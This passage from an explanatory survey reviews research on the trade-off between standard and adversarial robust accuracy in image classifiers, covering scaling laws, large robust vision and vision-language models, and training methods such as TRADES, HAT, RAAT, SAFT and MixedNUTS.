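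These pictures help even though the generator was trained only on the original 50,000. Its output depends only on those 50,000 pictures, its design and random numbers, so it cannot contain any new facts about cats or trucks. A generator can help only if its design makes it generalise better from the same pictures than the classifier would alone.

In the Gaussian example from the theory section, each input had ten million numbers with a true mean of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 100, and the learner had ten labelled examples. A generator that estimated a separate mean for each number from these examples would be off by about 32 on each, as the classifier's weights were. A classifier trained on a million of the generator's samples would learn the same errors, and its robust accuracy would stay near zero.

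Now suppose the generator is built on the assumption that all the means are equal. It can then average 100 million noisy values to estimate one mean, with an error of only about 0.01. A thousand samples from this generator would be almost as good as a thousand real examples, which gave 99.9% robust accuracy in the earlier table. The same assumption could have been built into the classifier, but training on the samples makes that unnecessary.

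Diffusion models for photographs presumably have useful assumptions of this kind, though nobody can state them as simply. New pictures also stop the classifier from memorising how to resist attacks on the original 50,000, the problem that Carmon and colleagues saw late in training. The pictures may not need to be realistic to provide this second benefit, since Gowal and colleagues found that even pictures drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution could improve robustness.

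Carmon and colleagues' standard network, trained only on the original pictures, reached 96.0% standard accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' robust network scored about 7.3 points lower, and Wang and colleagues' about 2.8 points lower. These figures probably understate the gap to a matching standard network, because the robust networks were much larger and a standard network of the same size might also have gained from the generated pictures. Even so, Wang and colleagues' 2023 network kept far more of its standard accuracy than earlier robust networks and resisted attacks better, with no real pictures beyond the original training set. Much of the accuracy that robust networks lost in 2019 was therefore not a necessary result of robustness at this budget.

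## Experiments with larger models and larger datasets

The best robust networks trained on generated images were also larger than earlier ones, so size may explain part of their progress. In theory, a smooth fit requires many parameters, according to Bubeck and Sellke's law, and a small network may have to drop features to become robust. But a larger network can resist attacks better without narrowing the gap in standard accuracy between robust and standard models, because size helps standard models too. If doubling a network's size raises the robust version's standard accuracy from 80% to 85% and the standard version's from 88% to 93%, the gap is still eight points. The largest experiments rarely include a standard model of the same size trained on the same data.

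### A scaling law for robust training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, using the TRADES loss and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They also varied the quality of the pictures, which they measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance). A lower FID means that the generated pictures resemble real ones more closely, and 0 is a perfect match. Their main formula is

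L = A/Nᵃ + B′/Dᵇ + E′

B′ = B · (1 + FID)ˢ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)ᵗ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a, b, s and t are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but E′ remains however large both become. Low-quality images raise E′, so adding more of them cannot fully make up for their poor quality.

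Bartoldson and colleagues convert the predicted loss L into robust accuracy, but the law makes no separate prediction for standard accuracy.

Training took about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, so the fitted runs ranged from roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. According to the law, the best network size and dataset size grow at nearly the same rate as computing increases. With ten times as much computing, the best network is about 3.0 times as large and the best dataset about 3.3 times.

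By this rule, the record-holding network that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained in 2023 was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters, instead of 267 million, on more images. Its standard accuracy was nearly the same as the larger network's, at 93.1%, and its robust accuracy was about a point higher, at 71.6%, so the 2023 network was not limited by a shortage of parameters.

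Their best network trained on 500 million samples and used more than 10²¹ operations. It reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with the 79-million-parameter network, its robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher, but its standard accuracy was only 0.6 points higher. Carmon and colleagues' standard network still had 2.3 points higher standard accuracy than their best network, although it was smaller and trained without generated images.

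With perfect images and unlimited computing, the law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. That is nearly ten orders of magnitude more computing than the runs used to fit the law, so the predicted limit is uncertain. A different formula gave a similar limit, but both describe one family of networks trained in one way.

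### Attacks that also change what people see

A robustness benchmark assumes that no permitted change alters the true label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three team members classified the attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the originals.

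On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, 25% below their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people also labelled correctly all 7,371 pictures that the network still classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicts.

Some attacked pictures no longer showed any clear object, and others seemed to show an object of the wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 pictures (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

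Invalid pictures limit the attainable score because the benchmark keeps the original label. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that everyone sees a dog, a network that answers "dog" agrees with people but is scored as wrong. A network could lose about seven points of robust accuracy on these pictures without losing any standard accuracy. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.5% to 96.5%.

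The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The figures imply that people were only 85% to 89% accurate on the originals, so a third or more of their errors would probably have occurred without an attack. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. Only three people were tested, all from the research team.

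Even so, the test weakens the argument that human vision proves that perfect robustness is possible. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on standard networks fooled people who had little time to look. Attacks on robust networks can fool even people who have extra time. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can resist the faint patterns that mislead standard networks, but not that one can classify every picture correctly under attacks with a budget of 8/255.

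Ambiguous pictures could also lower standard accuracy, since preliminary results from the same team suggest that attacks during training create them too. The network then has to learn to label a picture that looks like a dog as "horse", which could lead it to misclassify real dogs. A larger network or dataset would not remove this conflict, because the attacker would alter the new pictures in the same way. The conflict could still arise even though Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes lie far apart, because an altered horse can look like a dog without being close, pixel by pixel, to any dog photograph in the dataset.

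### A billion parameters and a billion pictures

Adversarial training takes much more computation on ImageNet's larger photographs. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a standard accuracy loss of about 10% for vision transformers on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, then increased the size of the largest robust networks from about 200 million parameters to one billion.

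AdvXL saves computing by training in two stages. The first, much longer stage uses shrunken pictures and attacks of only one or two steps. The second uses full-size pictures and three-step attacks. Most of the extra pictures come from the web and have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked picture to its caption. A separate text network, already trained and kept fixed, turns the captions into lists of numbers for this comparison.

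The table gives results for three sizes of vision transformer (base, large and huge) against a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255. ImageNet-21K is a larger, labelled version of ImageNet with about 13 million images. LAION-400M contains about 400 million images from the web, and DataComp-1B contains about 1.3 billion.

| Network | Pictures added to ImageNet | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
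| Base | None | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | None | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | None | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K, same length of training | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION-400M, longer training | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B, longer training | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, going from the large to the huge network raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points but robust accuracy by only 0.2. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same change raised standard accuracy by 1.8 points and robust accuracy by 2.2. Larger networks seem to need more images to become more robust, as the CIFAR-10 scaling law also suggests. More varied images helped even when the total number of samples seen in training stayed the same, with ImageNet-21K raising the large network's standard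 accuracy by 1.0 point and its robust accuracy by 1.4.

After further training on higher-resolution images, the huge network reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The billion-parameter network had the same standard accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy. The most robust earlier network in the comparison had scored 78.9% and 59.6%. Increasing model size and data together therefore raised both accuracies considerably, but the last increase in model size improved only robust accuracy.

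The billion-parameter network also resisted many attacks of kinds not used in its training. It classified 70.4% of pictures correctly under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75, where the budget limits the sum of all the changes. Both figures were about 13 to 14 percentage points above the previous best for networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

It is less clear how much accuracy these networks lose by being robust, because Wang and colleagues give no results for standard networks of the same size trained on the same pictures. Among the published standard models that Bunzel collected, the median ImageNet accuracy is 82.6% and the best is 91.0%. The largest robust networks are more accurate than the median standard model but seven percentage points less accurate than the best. Those standard models differ in size and training data, so the seven-point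 gap does not measure the accuracy lost to robustness.

Generated images can also support training at this scale. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) enlarged both the network and the set of generated images and reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, slightly above AdvXL.

### Robust vision-language models

Robust versions of models that connect images and language can be compared more closely with standard ones. OpenAI's CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle new classes without further training.

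Training CLIP already takes a lot of compute, and adversarial training takes several times more, so engineers first tried to make the finished model robust by briefly fine-tuning it on adversarial ImageNet images. TeCoA uses class labels for this fine-tuning, while FARE does not. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead used adversarial images from the start of training. Its model, ΔCLIP, was trained on DataComp-1B, with the images altered during training to make the model match them to the wrong captions.

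They compared these models with two standard ones, the original CLIP and an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The TeCoA and FARE models in the table were trained against adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that are hard for networks to classify, and ObjectNet is another test of object recognition.

| Standard accuracy on | CLIP | OpenCLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
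|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 72.8% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 46.5% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 46.1% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 59.9% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 63.3% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 89.6% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 91.7% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 75.6% | 38.4% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| Satellite images | 62.6% | 62.3% | 22.5% | 18.2% | 37.8% |

TeCoA and FARE started from the CLIP model in the first column, so the networks compared here are the same size. On ImageNet, TeCoA lost only 0.6 points, but it lost 51 points on ImageNet-A, 40 on recognizing car models and 41 on recognizing flowers. A TeCoA model trained with half the budget scored 80.1% on ImageNet, above the original CLIP, yet lost 38 points on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning on ImageNet improves a model's accuracy on ImageNet, which hides the accuracy it loses by becoming robust. Anyone who tested only on ImageNet would conclude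 that robustness barely reduced accuracy, and would miss the much larger losses on other tasks.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfitted to ImageNet, whose images are much less varied than CLIP's original training data. ΔCLIP supports this explanation because it kept most of its accuracy on other datasets. It was also more robust, with 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA, 35.4% for FARE and 0% for standard CLIP.

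ΔCLIP's results do not establish that web-scale training can make a model robust without reducing its accuracy. ΔCLIP is larger than the standard models in the table, works on higher-resolution pictures and learned from a different dataset, partly with computer-written captions. Each of these differences could have raised its accuracy and hidden a loss from adversarial training. ΔCLIP and OpenCLIP both scored 25 points below CLIP on ImageNet-A, even though OpenCLIP had no adversarial training, so the training data clearly matter. The drop on satellite images is harder to explain by training data, since both standard models scored about 62% and ΔCLIP scored 38%. Under attack, ΔCLIP's accuracy on these images fell to 5%.

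The same team then used ΔCLIP as the image network in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, LLaVA scored 76.6% with a standard CLIP of the same resolution and 75.9% with ΔCLIP. On questions about text in pictures, the scores were 46.1% and 45.1%. The loss was small on these tasks, although ΔCLIP again had the advantage of being larger.

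In a further step, they trained the whole question-answering model on attacked pictures. This gives a comparison in which the size and the starting image network stay the same:

| Further training | VQAv2, no attack | VQAv2, attack at 4/255 | VQAv2, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

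With the larger budget, the model's accuracy rose by 11.3 points under the strongest attack and fell by 5.3 points without an attack. With the smaller budget, accuracy without an attack fell by only 1.0 point, and the model had the best result at 4/255. Even a large model trained on more than a billion images therefore loses standard accuracy when it is made more robust, and it loses more with the larger budget.

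### How ordinary fine-tuning changes robustness

Engineers usually fine-tune large models without adversarial training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked how this affects a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods and repeatedly measured robust accuracy on five datasets, using a 15-step PGD attack at 1/255. The methods ranged from updating every weight to updating only the last layer. Some changed small parts of the network, such as the constants added in each layer (BitFit), or inserted small trainable modules (Compacter).

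Robust and standard accuracy rose together at first, because the new parts of the network started with random weights and had to learn the task. Then robust accuracy peaked and fell while standard accuracy kept rising. On Caltech-256, most methods brought standard accuracy to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end.

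The size of the drop in robust accuracy depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while standard accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech-256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, robust accuracy fell sharply as standard accuracy gained its last ten points. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that a network can separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes using features it has already learned, but must learn finer and more fragile details to tell bird species apart. BitFit gave the best balance between standard and robust accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets, and Compacter did on the other three. Updating every weight or only the last layer usually did worse.

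The network's size did not change during fine-tuning, so limited capacity alone cannot explain why robust accuracy rose and then fell. The pattern is consistent with networks gaining their last points of accuracy from non-robust features, but the experiments measured accuracy and did not examine the features. They also do not show how much accuracy a robust model must lose, because none of the models was adversarially trained and the attack budget was an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

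The team also tested whether models fine-tuned on one style of picture, such as clip art, could recognise the same objects in other styles. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with standard accuracy and then levelled off, without the decline seen in adversarial robustness.

### Large standard models under visible changes

The same distinction matters for a result that seems to show a large benefit from size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They changed the test pictures in mostly visible ways, such as shifting colours, overlaying geometric patterns, adding objects, blurring or otherwise distorting the picture, and using artistic versions of the objects. For each model, they measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures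 that the model gets wrong after the change.

The success rate fell by 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually had more training data, so the first figure partly reflects model size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points and that of size to 12.5. The quality of the data also seemed to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected pictures and was wrong only 10.3% of the time after these changes. Models trained on about 155 times as many pictures from the web did slightly worse.

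Six volunteers sorted pictures into ten classes, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% even under the heaviest geometric pattern. The best networks in that comparison classified about 87% of such pictures correctly.

None of these changes used a network's gradients to find its weaknesses, so the fitted trends do not predict robust accuracy as AutoAttack measures it. The trends also do not show whether robustness lowers accuracy, because they compare models of different sizes, not matched standard and robust models. One of the 36 models was OpenAI's CLIP with 428 million parameters, trained on 400 million pictures. When Wang, Xie and colleagues used gradients to attack a higher-resolution version of that model, with a budget of 4/255, it misclassified every tested picture in all fifteen of their classification datasets.

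## Experiments that change the training method or combine two models

The largest robust networks usually differed from earlier ones in size, data and training method all at once. An experiment that changes only the method tests more directly whether the method causes the loss of accuracy. In such experiments, new training methods have recovered at most a few percentage points of standard accuracy. Combining a robust network with a standard one has recovered more.

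### The curve traced by TRADES

A single method can produce many pairs of standard and robust accuracy, depending on its settings. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, the weight that the TRADES loss gives to consistent predictions under attack. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031, about 8/255, and they measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack. Seven of the ten settings gave these results:

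| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per standard point lost, from the row above | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – | 58.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 | 63.6% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 | 65.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 0.6 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.3 | 66.2% |

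Each added point of robust accuracy tends to lower standard accuracy more as a model becomes more robust. A larger Wide ResNet had a standard accuracy of 95.3% after standard training, 88.6% with β = 1 and 84.9% with β = 6. Raising β from 1 to 6 added 7.5 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by 3.7 points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

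A new method moves the whole curve only if it does better than changing β would. Ranking methods by the average of the two accuracies, as many papers do, can mislead because raising β from 1 to 3 increases the average by 0.9 points without any change of method.

Comparisons across papers are also unreliable. Mądry and colleagues' network had a standard accuracy of 87.3%, but Zhang and colleagues got only 85.5% when they trained a network by the same method. The best evidence therefore comes from researchers who train networks by the older methods as well as their own.

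### Boundaries pushed further than necessary

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training makes margins larger than necessary in certain directions, which lowers standard accuracy. A picture's margin in a given direction is the distance it can move that way before it crosses the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Resisting attacks requires a margin of at least ε.

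Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) addresses this by adding deliberately mislabelled examples. It doubles the adversarial change to a training picture and gives the result the label that a standard network assigns to the ordinary adversarial example. Suppose an attack can move a cat picture 8 levels towards the dogs, and real dog pictures begin 16 levels away. If adversarial training puts the boundary at 20 levels, the network misclassifies some real dogs as cats. A helper example at 16 levels, labelled "dog", pulls the boundary back to between 8 and 16, where the network classifies both the attacked cat and the real dogs correctly.

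*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares HAT with TRADES on CIFAR-100. HAT's published accuracies with a ResNet-18 were 59.2% standard and 23.8% robust, while the TRADES network trained for the paper scored 55.4% and 24.5%. HAT's standard accuracy was 3.8 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.8 points lower, a better trade-off than lowering β gave at the robust end of the CIFAR-10 curve. But different groups trained the two networks, so some of the difference may come from other settings.

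*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a small artificial example in which two classes form noisy rings in three dimensions and can be separated by the third coordinate. Adversarial training raised a small network's robust accuracy from 56% to 77% but lowered its standard accuracy from 100% to 92%, because it pushed the boundary without limit along the third coordinate. The paper's method, TART, avoids training on attacks that point steeply away from the surface on which the data lie, and it reached 96% standard and 79% robust accuracy. Since the task and the type of network stayed the same, at least half of the eight-point loss in standard accuracy came from the training method.

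*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that margins become excessive partly because training uses the same attack budget for every picture. A full-strength attack can move a picture near the boundary well into another class's region. Training then teaches the network to mislabel ordinary pictures in that region.

### Weaker attacks on borderline pictures

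Wang, Ye and colleagues tested whether adversarial training needs full-strength attacks on borderline pictures. They called a picture borderline if the network classified it correctly but could be fooled by an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual. While training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they weakened the attacks on these pictures to a tenth or left them out. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the weakened attacks improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other pictures instead greatly reduced robustness.

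Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses this result and adds a second term to the loss:

L(θ, x*, y) + λ · JS( p(w·a′ + (1 − w)·b′), w·p(a) + (1 − w)·p(b) )

Here x* is the picture after a full-strength attack, or after a tenth-strength attack if that is enough to fool the network. The pictures a and b are two randomly cropped and flipped copies of the original, a′ and b′ are their attacked versions, and w is a random number between 0 and 1. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two lists of probabilities. The second term, which applies only to pictures the network classifies correctly, trains the network to make its prediction for a blend of the two attacked copies match the same blend of its predictions for the clean copies.

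Ordinary adversarial training treats an attack as noise that the network should ignore. Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that the network's internal response should instead change with the picture, as long as its final answer stays the same. They expect this to produce simpler decision boundaries that work better on new pictures.

### Pictures that attacks still fool

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) had reached a similar idea by studying the attacks that still succeed after adversarial training. Wang and Liu measured how much an attack changed the network's raw outputs, the numbers it converts into probabilities. Successful attacks changed these outputs more than unsuccessful ones did in a standard network, but less in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 result counts against what most earlier researchers had assumed, that the network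 had not learned the successfully attacked pictures well enough.

They concluded that the network already responds very little to these attacks, and that the boundary lies too close to the pictures. Forcing the response even lower would remove information that could help move the boundary. But the measurement may instead reflect that attacks still succeed on the pictures the network is uncertain about, where a small change is enough to flip the answer. Networks often give larger raw outputs for pictures they classify confidently, so an attack can change those outputs a lot without flipping the answer.

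RPAT can be added to existing forms of adversarial training. It takes the image halfway between a picture and its attacked version, and penalises the network if its outputs for that image differ from the average of its outputs for the other two. If the raw score for "cat" is 6 on the original and 2 under attack, it should be 4 at the halfway point. The outputs then change at a steady rate from the original to the attacked version.

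The two papers used the same baseline results, averaged over three runs of a ResNet-18, so their methods can be compared directly. The table also includes consistency training, an older method that trains the network to give similar predictions for two attacked copies of the same picture. Each entry gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
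|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.9% / 46.7% | 56.6% / 25.0% | 46.3% / 17.1% |
| RAAT | 83.7% / 47.9% | 58.5% / 25.7% | 46.8% / 17.9% |
| Adversarial training with RPAT | 83.2% / 48.0% | 58.2% / 24.9% | 47.7% / 17.8% |
| Consistency training | 83.4% / 47.7% | 58.5% / 25.4% | 46.5% / 17.6% |
| Consistency training with RPAT | 84.1% / 49.0% | 60.3% / 26.3% | 49.7% / 18.8% |

RAAT improved both standard and robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets, so it improved the trade-off between them. On CIFAR-10, it beat consistency training by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on each measure, about as much as RAAT's results varied between runs. Consistency training with RPAT, from the earlier paper, scored higher than RAAT on both measures for every dataset.

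Wang and Liu added RPAT to four training methods on the three datasets, and both standard and robust accuracy rose in nine of the twelve cases. In two others, one accuracy rose and the other fell by less than 0.2 points. The remaining case was MART, a method that puts more weight on misclassified pictures, on CIFAR-10. There, adding RPAT lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, a worse trade-off than any on the TRADES curve.

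Both methods therefore shift the trade-off curve slightly in most settings. With a larger Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised robust accuracy from 51.0% to 51.8% and left standard accuracy at 87.5%. That is still about eight points below the 95.3% that Zhang and colleagues' slightly deeper Wide ResNet reached with standard training.

### Updating only a few weights

Adversarial training might also lower accuracy by changing weights that have little to do with robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, published in October 2026, tests this idea on networks pretrained on ImageNet. Its method, SAFT, first runs adversarial training for one pass through the data and adds up each weight's gradient magnitudes. It then starts again from the pretrained network and updates only the 5% of weights with the largest totals, mostly from the main layers.

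In a fully trained vision transformer (ViT-B), the 5% of weights with the largest gradients on attacked pictures accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting them to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.5%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut standard accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these weights matter for ordinary pictures too. The weights have to be selected using attacked pictures, because updating the 5% with the largest gradients on clean pictures gave only 54.3% standard and 25.4% robust accuracy.

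The table compares SAFT with adversarial training of the whole network, again with AutoAttack at 8/255. Swin-B is another type of vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | Before adversarial training: standard | All weights updated: standard / robust | SAFT: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% / 41.2% | 82.6% / 41.6% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 83.1% / 40.5% | 78.1% / 38.5% |
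| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 72.0% / 35.9% | 67.4% / 33.2% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 64.1% / 22.6% | 62.6% / 21.8% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 80.9% | 58.8% / 14.9% | 54.4% / 14.3% |

SAFT had lower standard and robust accuracy than full training in four of the five cases. In the fifth, it lost 2.5 points of standard accuracy and gained 0.5 points of robust accuracy. With the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10, it gained 0.8 points of standard accuracy and lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy, about what a small change in β would do. SAFT therefore does not improve on the trade-off that full training achieves, and the paper acknowledges that the trade-off remains. SAFT does save memory, and it usually does better on both measures than LoRA, the most common way to fine-tune a large network with fewer resources.

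The results are evidence against the idea that changing the original weights causes the loss of accuracy. More than 95% of ViT-B's weights kept their original values, yet its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13.7 points. Accuracy was higher when more weights could change, rising from 81.5% when SAFT updated 1% of them to 82.7% with 7% and 85.0% with all of them. A network apparently needs to adjust many weights to compensate for the patterns it can no longer use safely.

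### Separate statistics for attacked pictures

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to raise standard accuracy. The paper puts the usual drop in standard accuracy from adversarial training at about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. It attributes the drop to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations by their mean and variance over a batch of pictures. Adversarial pictures produce activations with a different mean and variance from clean ones, so statistics computed over both together don't suit either kind.

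AdvProp uses two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean pictures and one for attacked pictures, and shares all other weights. Each training step adds the loss on a clean batch to the loss on its attacked version. At test time, the network uses only the layers for clean pictures. AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points on ImageNet.

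Training the shared weights on adversarial examples therefore need not reduce standard accuracy. But switching the normalisation layers changes the function the network computes, so AdvProp produces something closer to two models that share most of their weights, not one classifier that is both accurate and robust. Someone using both would need to know whether a picture had been attacked, which an attacker would try to hide.

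### Mixing the outputs of two models

MixedNUTS, which Bai, Zhou and colleagues described in 2024, combines a standard network and a robust one without retraining either. It averages their probabilities, with more weight on the robust network. The method relies on the fact that robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Before averaging, it widens this difference with a simple adjustment to the robust network's outputs.

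Suppose a mixture gives the robust network a weight of 0.6 and the standard one 0.4. On an ordinary picture of a dog, the robust network gives 45% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", while the standard network gives 99% to "dog". The mixture gives 64% to "dog", which is right. On an attacked dog picture, the standard network gives 100% to "cat", but the robust network gives 90% to "dog" and 5% to "cat". The mixture is still right, with 54% for "dog" and 43% for "cat". With these weights, the mixture always picks the robust network's top class if that class leads every other by more than 67 percentage points in the robust network's output.

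On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of standard accuracy over the robust network and lost only 0.87 points of robust accuracy under attacks designed for the mixture. This is a far better trade-off than changing β gives.

A mixture is a function from pictures to labels, so it counts as a classifier in theorems like the one by Tsipras and colleagues. If it is more accurate than a robust network and equally robust, the network's extra errors were not necessary for that level of robustness. But this would not show that a single network of ordinary size could do the same, or that training could produce such a network, because the mixture has the capacity of both its networks and the standard one may have learned from more data.

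It also cannot show that accuracy and robustness are fully compatible. When a robust network withstands attacks on fewer than half of the test pictures, the mixture can use fragile patterns on many of the others without losing robust accuracy. This is possible even under the Tsipras distribution. In the worked example from the theory section, a classifier with 45% robust accuracy can have a standard accuracy of up to 97.6%, compared with 95% for the most robust classifier. A mixture can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy at today's levels of robustness even if perfect robustness would necessarily reduce standard accuracy.

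MeanSparse, published by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues in 2024, changes a single robust network after training. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the training data, then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean. If a feature has a mean of 2 and the threshold is 0.2, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2. These small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can combine many of them.

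Applied to the best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3% and barely changed standard accuracy. It therefore improved the tradeoff slightly by adding robustness, without recovering lost accuracy. The replacement step has a gradient of zero near the mean, which can hide weaknesses from gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack also uses random search, which offers some protection against missing those weaknesses.

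### Inserting pixels that carry no information

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (February 2026), Bai, Wang and colleagues raised standard accuracy and observed the effect on robustness. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels between the original ones. A ResNet-18 with standard training scored 90.47% on the original pictures and 95.63% on the enlarged ones.

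Bai, Wang and colleagues argue that the constant pixels make training easier by breaking symmetries among the weights. The larger input could also explain the gain. The first layer of their network moves across the picture two pixels at a time, which discards much more detail from a picture 32 pixels wide than from an enlarged one.

They report that the gain in accuracy came with a loss of robustness, but the evidence for that loss is weak. Neither network was adversarially trained, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was almost zero from the start. It fell from 0.07% to 0.00% under PGD and from 0.01% to 0.00% under AutoAttack. The attacker could also change the inserted pixels, which do not exist in the original pictures.

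Bai, Wang and colleagues also tested where the attacks acted by resetting the inserted pixels to their constant value after an attack. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 86.25%. That figure is not a measure of robust accuracy, because an attacker who knew about the reset would change only the original pixels. Another reason for caution is that a simple ten-step attack reduced accuracy to 60.02%, much lower than AutoAttack did. The outcome also depended on the spacing. When the enlargement only doubled the picture's width and height, standard accuracy was 95.13%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero even after the reset.

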